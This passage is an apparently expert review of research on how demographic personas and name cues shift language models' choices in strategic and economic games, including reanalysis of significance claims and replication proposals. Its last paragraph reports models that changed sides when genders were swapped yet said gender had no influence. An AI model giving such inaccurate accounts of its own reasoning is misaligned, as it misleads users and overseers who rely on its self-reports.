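Jia and colleagues repeated the regressions for thirteen models with a chain-of-thought prompt and concluded that the prompt increases the number of demographic traits with a significant influence. But comparing the same thirteen models with and without the prompt gives mixed results.

| Thirteen models, 286 coefficients | Expected by chance | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
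|---|---|---|---|
| Starred at the 5% level | 14.3 | 19 | 13 |
| Starred at the 1% level | 2.9 | 3 | 8 |
| Models with at least one starred trait | 8.8 | 9 | 8 |

By the usual 5% standard, the number of significant traits falls. (Each column is also missing one or two significance stars, and adding them gives counts of 21 and 14.) The claim holds only at the 1% level, where eight results are significant. If the tests were independent, chance would produce eight or more about 1% of the time. Four of the eight come from the two Granite models, whose results conflict. An Asian persona raises estimated depth by 0.859 in the 3-billion-parameter version and lowers it by 1.107 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

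One coefficient passes a Bonferroni correction for the 286 tests. An atheist persona raises GLM-4's estimated depth by 0.616, with a standard error of 0.157. This coefficient would narrowly fail a correction that covered both tables, and without the chain-of-thought prompt it was only 0.026.

The second set of regressions can also serve as a rough check on the first, since a stable effect should show up in both. None of the 19 traits starred without chain of thought is starred for the same model with it, and 14 of the 19 coefficients change sign. Gender is a good example:

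| Female persona | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.274 (0.126) | −0.036 (0.029) |
| Claude 3 Opus | +0.146 (0.047) | −0.056 (0.068) |
| Granite 3B | +0.190 (0.056) | +0.279 (0.227) |
| QwQ-32B | +0.067 (0.063) | +0.217 (0.074) |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | +0.023 (0.026) | −0.700 (0.316) |

Such reversals may occur because fairness depends on the prompt, as Jia and colleagues would argue, but they could also come from false positives, which would disappear or change sign at random when the experiment is repeated. Even a real effect would be weak evidence of how a model generally treats women if it reversed whenever the prompt asked for reasoning.

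A trait's effect may not differ between two conditions even if it is significant in only one. The right test divides the difference between the two coefficients by its standard error. The paper gives two examples of new bias under chain of thought. Gemma's coefficient for a Jewish persona went from −0.144 to +0.316, a difference of 2.9 standard errors, which is strong evidence for a single test but weaker for an example picked from 286. InternLM's coefficient for an atheist persona went from +0.038 to −0.472, a difference of only 1.8 standard errors. Jia and colleagues call InternLM "initially unbiased", although its coefficient for an asexual persona was starred as significant before the prompt changed.

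The size of the coefficients can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V2.5's coefficient for female personas is thirty times larger with chain of thought, but its standard error is also twelve times larger. The model's depth estimates became much noisier, and noisy estimates can produce large coefficients, whether positive or negative.

### Does distillation add bias?

Jia and colleagues report that distilling R1 into six smaller models made the smaller models more sensitive to demographic features, citing the distilled versions of Llama 8B and 70B. They warn that distilled models may inherit hidden biases from their teacher model.

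Distilled models are no more likely than the others to show a significant effect. They have 8 starred coefficients out of 132 (6.1%), and the other sixteen models have 22 out of 352 (6.3%). Adding the three missing stars brings both rates to 6.8%.

Comparing individual models doesn't support the claim either. Llama 8B is the only model in the study that appears both with and without distillation, and neither version has any starred traits. The distilled Llama 70B has two, for personas over 55 (−0.242) and Asian personas (−0.298), but there is no undistilled 70B version to compare it with. An average model would have about one by chance alone. The distilled Qwen 7B has four, the most of any distilled model. A model unaffected by the persona would have four or more about 2% of the time, so there would be a 39% chance of this happening in at least one of 22 such models.

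These regressions provide no evidence that distillation transferred R1's biases to its six students, though distillation may well transmit biases in general. If it had done so here, the students' coefficients should resemble R1's. R1 has starred coefficients for three traits: homosexual (+0.303), rural (+0.157) and little schooling (−0.179). Only 5 of the students' 18 coefficients for these traits have the same sign as R1's, and all six rural coefficients have the opposite sign.

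### A shift in τ need not be a shift in reasoning

Even a coefficient that passed every correction would show only that a trait changed the estimate of τ. In the fits without personas, that estimate was often arbitrary because γ was zero. The paper does not report γ for the fits with personas. If they have the same problem, some of the regressions use τ values that merely reflect where the fitting software stopped. The risk is greatest for GLM-4 and DeepSeek-V2.5, whose γ was nearly always zero without personas. These two models account for four of the 30 stars, and GLM-4 also has the strongest result with chain of thought.

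Arbitrary values of τ that are unrelated to the persona would make the estimates noisier and hide real effects, but they would not add false positives. However, a persona can also push a model into the range where τ is arbitrary. Suppose a model cooperates in 10 of 30 Prisoner's Dilemma replies with one persona and in 16 with a kinder one. The first gets a τ of about 0.4. No depth of reasoning can explain the second, so γ is zero and the software may report any value for τ. It reported 1.39 for GLM-4, whose own fit had the same problem. With a value like that, the kinder persona would seem to reason more deeply, although only its willingness to cooperate changed.

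Changes in caution cause a similar problem, and mentioning risk preferences in the prompt encourages them. A more cautious persona looks like a deeper reasoner in the baseline stag hunt, where the safe action is the best response, but like a shallower one in the high-payoff version, where the risky action is the best response. Regressions on the two games could therefore show opposite effects on a group's depth of reasoning, even if the model's thinking about its opponent hasn't changed.

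Jia and colleagues suggest that persona effects come from associations in the training text between groups and behaviour, possibly modified by later training on human feedback. This is a reasonable guess, but they do not test it, and the effects need to be established first.

### How large an effect to expect

Other work gives little reason to expect a persona alone to have a large effect. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, tested 50 personas in a Risk-like board game in which players fight for control of a map. The personas were chosen to differ as much as possible in traits such as strategic thinking, military experience and willingness to take risks. Before the game, four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, set priorities for each persona, such as whether to attack the strongest player. A program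 then chose moves according to those priorities.

When the models set the priorities directly, the priorities differed little between personas. Models given personas associated with strategic thinking played better only when they first answered a personality questionnaire in character and a formula turned the answers into priorities. Licato and colleagues built the link between answers and priorities into the formula, so part of the effect comes from their design. If an experienced soldier and someone with no interest in strategy lead to similar priorities, changing "male" to "female" in a list of ten characteristics will probably have even less effect.

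Licato and colleagues also cite earlier studies with mixed results. Hu and Collier found that persona variables explained less than 10% of the variation in how people labelled subjective texts. Phelps and Russell got conflicting results within a single study, which Licato and colleagues take as a sign that persona effects depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Jia and colleagues used a single template, so their regressions cannot separate the effect of a trait from the effect of how it was phrased.

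### Which effects to test again, and how

The gender effect in Granite 3B is the best candidate for replication. It has the largest ratio in the main table and is the only one of the three significant gender effects that keeps its sign with chain of thought. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o are also worth testing again because the paper's main claim is based on them. Three other effects have enough statistical support to justify testing them again: divorced personas in the distilled Qwen 7B and, with chain of thought, atheist personas in GLM-4 and Jewish personas in Gemma. The claims about homosexual and bisexual personas in GPT-4o and about distillation need no replication, because the original data do not support them.

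Registering six tests before collecting data would raise the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0001 to 0.0083. The registration should specify the model, trait, game and expected direction of the effect. The outcome should be the choice itself, such as the defection rate or the number requested, so that the result does not depend on whether τ can be estimated.

The games should show whether a demographic trait changes the model's reasoning or the values it assigns to the player. If a trait shifts cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not requests in the 11–20 game, it has probably changed the values. The prompt should make clear whether the description applies to the player, the user or the opponent, and should leave out any remark about risk preferences.

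Each persona also needs many wordings. "A woman", "Maria, who is playing this game" and "the player is female" describe the same trait, so an effect that appears with only one of them comes from the phrase rather than the trait. Twenty wordings with 40 replies each would give 800 replies per persona. If the wordings have similar effects, that is about enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in defection from 68% to 75% at the stricter threshold. If the wordings differ a lot, adding wordings will help more than adding replies to each.

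Finally, the experiment should include a condition with no persona and others with traits that should not matter, such as being born in March or being left-handed. Researchers could then count how often they find significant effects of irrelevant traits. If left-handedness appears to change a model's depth of reasoning as often as religion does, the procedure is producing the effects.

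## Demographic cues in bargaining and trust games

Other experiments test demographic cues by measuring how much money a model offers, accepts or entrusts to someone. This avoids the arbitrary estimates of reasoning depth that weakened the persona regressions in the 22-model study. Demographic cues do change the amounts models choose, in some cases by thousands of dollars for a loan or a recommended salary. Whether the models are reproducing real differences between groups is less clear, because few of these studies have enough human data on the same task.

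### Three games with ten dollars

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the proposed division, and then neither gets anything. In the trust game, the first player sends some of the money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return.

| Game, with $10 to start | Second player's response | First player gets | Second player gets |
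|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: gives $4 | none | $6 | $4 |
| Ultimatum: offers $4 | accepts | $6 | $4 |
| Ultimatum: offers $4 | rejects | $0 | $0 |
| Trust: sends $4, which becomes $12 | returns $6 | $12 | $6 |
| Trust: sends $4, which becomes $12 | returns nothing | $6 | $12 |

If both players care only about money, a dictator gives nothing. A responder in the ultimatum game accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers as little as possible. The second player in the trust game returns nothing, so the first sends nothing.

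*Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) cites an average human gift of 28.3% across 616 dictator game experiments. According to *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024), people usually offer 40–50% in the ultimatum game, and responders reject offers of 10% about nine times out of ten. For the trust game, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a human benchmark of $5.97 sent out of $10 on average.

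The amount a player sends in a trust game reflects both generosity and the hope of getting something back. To separate these motives, researchers compare it with the amount sent in a dictator game where the money also triples but the second player can't return any. People sent $6.00 when a return was possible and $3.60 when it wasn't. GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30, so the hope of a return explains little of what it sent. If GPT-4 sends more to one group than to another, the difference more likely reflects greater generosity to that group than an expectation of a better return.

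In a 1994 experiment that *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes, dictator-game players gave more when the money was hypothetical. Models always play for hypothetical money, so unpaid human subjects make a fairer comparison than paid ones.

### Playing as a man, a pensioner or a mathematician

Two early studies used the persona method. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta and colleagues, 2023) tested for changes in models' performance on reasoning tasks, and Jia and colleagues (2024) studied risk preferences.

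Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model made five decisions: one as a dictator, one in each role of the ultimatum game, one in a public goods game and one in a test of risk-taking. For each decision, they collected 100 answers with no persona and 100 with each of 14 personas, using instructions such as "I want you to act as a male decision maker". The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

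| What changed | Significant differences from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Any persona | 100 of 280 (36%) |
| Sex, age, education or ethnicity | 42 of 160 (26%) |
| Occupation | 58 of 120 (48%) |
| Any persona, ultimatum responder only | 29 of 56 (52%) |
| Any persona, public goods game only | 7 of 56 (13%) |
| Multiple-choice answers instead of open ones | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Wang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so only about five of the 100 significant results should be false positives. Personas therefore changed these models' choices, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence from the regressions in the 22-model study.

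Each test compares a persona with no persona, so the results do not show that the models played differently as men than as women. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which male and female personas moved a model's answers in the same direction. Having a persona at all may matter more than which persona it is.

A statistically significant difference can also be tiny. Without a persona, GPT-4o gave $50 out of $100 in all 100 dictator games. If a persona led it to give $60 in six of 100 games, the difference would probably be significant, although the average gift would rise by only 60 cents.

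Two studies found sharply different effects of players' sex in the ultimatum game. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) gave both players a title and surname and asked models how the responder would react. In the most capable model, men accepted $2 out of $10 from women about 60% of the time, while women accepted it from men about 20% of the time. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no difference in Google's Gemma-7B. The model's offers averaged 46–48% for every combination of sexes, and its minimum acceptable offer was only about 4% higher for male than for female responders.

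There is no single human result that either model should match. Aher and colleagues note that experiments have repeatedly found sex differences in this game, but that these differences are inconsistent. In *Ethnicity and gender influence the decision making in a multinational state* (2020), Russian women made more generous offers than Russian men, while Yakut men and women did not differ significantly. A 40-point gap in acceptance between two pairings is probably too large, but a gap of zero could also be wrong for some populations.

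Some studies build a persona from a nationality or culture. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) describes a tribe to the model and has it answer as "a representative member" when dividing a day's pay. Because the persona is a typical member, the answers can't be expected to reproduce the differences between members. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) instead varied the language of the game, along with the players' personality and strategic knowledge, and found that outcomes changed. Language is at best an indirect cue to nationality, since people in any country can play in English.

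Language models appear to imitate people better when their personas are based on measured behaviour rather than demographic labels. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, concludes that a human-like identity alone does not make models behave like people in dictator games. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) instead gave models 21 measurements of individual economic behaviour, which brought their choices in the ultimatum game closer to people's, mainly when they played the responder.

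### Learning who the other player is

When a model keeps its own role and is told only a demographic trait of the other player, such as gender, a difference in treatment is closer to what people usually mean by discrimination. Xie, Chen and colleagues tested for such differences in the trust game with models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Most models sent more money to women than to men.

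In *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024) used surnames to signal race and "Mr." or "Ms." to signal sex. They tested Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's small Phi-2. The first player had $10 and the second had $2. The researchers ran 272 games for each combination of the players' race and sex, and calculated the model's average answer in each game from the probabilities it gave to the amounts from $0 to $10.

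The models predicted how much one named person, such as "Ms. Lopez", would send to another. This measures how much discrimination a model predicts from others, which may differ from how much it would show in its own decisions.

When the sender was an Asian woman, Phi-2 predicted larger amounts for women than for men among recipients of every race. The gap was largest for Hispanic recipients, with a Cohen's d of 1.63. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. When the sender was a White man, Phi-2's predictions showed an overall effect of the recipient's race but not of the recipient's sex.

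The d of 1.63 probably represents a gap of about 34 cents. It is large because the standard deviation covers only differences between pairs of names, since averaging over the probabilities removes the randomness in the model's answers. In the example games that Wei and colleagues print for Phi-2, that standard deviation is about 21 cents. Human players varied much more, with a standard deviation that averaged 23% of the permitted range across Wang and colleagues' five decisions. That would be $2.30 on a ten-dollar scale, which would make the d for a 34-cent gap about 0.15.

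Instruction tuning changed the average prediction much more than any name did. It raised the average from between $4 and $5 to over $7 in Llama 2, and lowered it to less than $2 in Mistral. Both models still showed significant effects of race and sex after tuning.

### Lending to a friend

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) replaced the abstract game with everyday decisions. In one, a user describes a friend who wants to start a business and asks the model for an exact loan amount. The description gives the friend's age, sex and religion and presents the friend as high or low in competence, kindness and honesty. Each model answered 1,728 times, and 201 people answered once each. The table shows the effect of each characteristic on the loan in dollars, with an asterisk marking effects significant at the 5% level.

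| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, not woman | +5,415* | +2,676* | +7,302* | +1,912* | +7,684* | −4,270 |
| Aged 60, not 20 | +23,155* | +16,626* | +34,683* | +10,788* | +14,517* | −4,174 |
| Muslim, not Christian | −6,156* | −4,955* | −554 | −275 | +925 | +3,746 |
| Jewish, not Christian | +3,017 | +1,749* | +13,860* | +2,619* | +13,094* | +4,518 |

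All five models lent more to men and much more to older people. The effects of religion varied more between models, and only GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini lent significantly less to Muslims.

Lerman and Dover conclude that the models have stronger demographic biases than people. The estimates for age point that way. For sex, the models favour men by about $5,000 on average, while the human estimate favours women by $4,270. The human effect is not significant, but with only 201 human answers, it would have to be much larger than a model's to reach significance. The data give no sign that people share the models' preference for men, but they can't show that people are less biased.

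The models favoured men when making start-up loans, but they showed no significant preference for men in three other trust scenarios. When they chose how many days to spend with a trip instructor, all five estimates favoured women, three of them significantly. When they chose how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter, only o3-mini showed a significant effect of sex, leaving the child with women for about ten minutes longer. Sex made no significant difference to how much they trusted a senior manager. The preference for men may therefore come from something specific to start-up loans, such as larger sums in texts about male founders.

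Two features of the design make the loan figures hard to interpret. The prompt told the models to decide "based on the given characteristics", which included sex and religion, and this encouraged them to use both. The regressions also control for each model's ratings of the friend's competence, kindness and honesty. If a model rated women as less competent and lent them less for that reason, the sex coefficient would leave out that part of the effect, which a simple comparison of average loans to men and women would include.

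### Advising a user on salary

A model can also treat its own users differently by sex. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked models for advice on negotiating a job offer, changing only the candidate's sex. In an exploratory study of 6,000 open-ended requests, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men. They then registered their predictions and sent 80,000 requests to four models, signalling sex only through first names and pronouns.

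All four models recommended higher targets for men. The gap was smallest in Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. Cohen's d ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. The average gap was $5,820 across all four models, but about $2,500 without Claude.

The models also ranked 25 other terms that the candidate could negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for female candidates, and company shares and relocation assistance higher for male candidates. Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The differences between the models' rankings for women and men correlated with these ratings at a magnitude of 0.71.

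The ratings show that the advice matches a stereotype, but not whether the stereotype is accurate. Born and colleagues acknowledge that women may on average value flexible work more than men do, but argue that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about their own preferences is still discrimination. This is a strong objection to the advice, though it would not apply to a simulation meant to reproduce group averages.

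A lower salary target is harder to defend as a matter of preference. It could be sound strategy, since a salary demand resembles an ultimatum offer. A higher demand earns more if the employer agrees, but it risks a refusal. If employers refused women's high demands more often than men's, a lower target might earn a woman more on average, but the advice would pass on the employers' discrimination. The study had no employers, so it can't test this. Either way, the user would not know that a man had received different advice.

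### Comparing the shifts with human differences

Human data can show whether members of the group identified by a cue behave differently and, separately, whether other people treat them differently. A model that sends more money to women could be predicting that women return more, or copying senders who favour women.

For the trust game, *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which men may have been slightly more trusting as senders, while men and women were equally trustworthy as recipients. If anything, a model that plays as a man should send slightly more. A model that sends more to women because it expects a better return is relying on an unfounded stereotype. If it sends women more out of generosity, researchers would need to compare it with human senders who know the recipient's sex to tell whether it resembles people.

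In a representative German sample that the same paper describes, trust and reciprocity rose and then fell with age among men and did not change with age among women. All five of Lerman and Dover's models, however, lent more to 40-year-olds than to 20-year-olds, and most to 60-year-olds. Repaying a business loan depends on more than willingness to reciprocate, so data on repayment by age would be a better comparison for the models' lending.

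Political affiliation is a promising cue to study because its effect on people is well established. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) cites several studies in which people gave more to supporters of their own party than to those of the rival party. It uses the difference between the two average gifts as a benchmark to check whether models playing as partisans match the human gap or exaggerate it.

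A match with human data can also be a coincidence. *EconEvals* (2025) gave six models 36 different user names and measured how patient their economic choices were. Race made no significant difference in any model. Sex made a significant difference only in Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose impatience score was 13.0% with women's names and 12.3% with men's. A worldwide survey also found women slightly less patient, so the model may be imitating people accurately, or the result may be chance. With two comparisons in each of six models, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result even if names had no effect.

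### Why the models disagree

The results probably conflict for several reasons. The studies use different tasks, and Lerman and Dover found that the same model can favour men in one task and women in another. Further training of the base model also matters, since it shifted Llama 2 and Mistral in opposite directions. Models also differ in how much their answers vary, so a cue that changes one model's answers may have no effect on a model that always splits the money equally.

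Other information in the prompt may also affect how much a name influences the answer. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, compared suggested salaries for security guards with stereotypically Black and White names. Candidates with White names got $672 more when the prompt contained little information and $690 more when it described the candidate in greater detail. The gap fell to $102 when the prompt included a number as a reference point, because that number bore directly on the answer and reduced the name's influence.

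Asking a model is not a reliable way to find out whether a cue affected its choice. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), models often changed which side they supported when the researchers swapped the sexes of the people in a dispute, but reported that gender had no influence.
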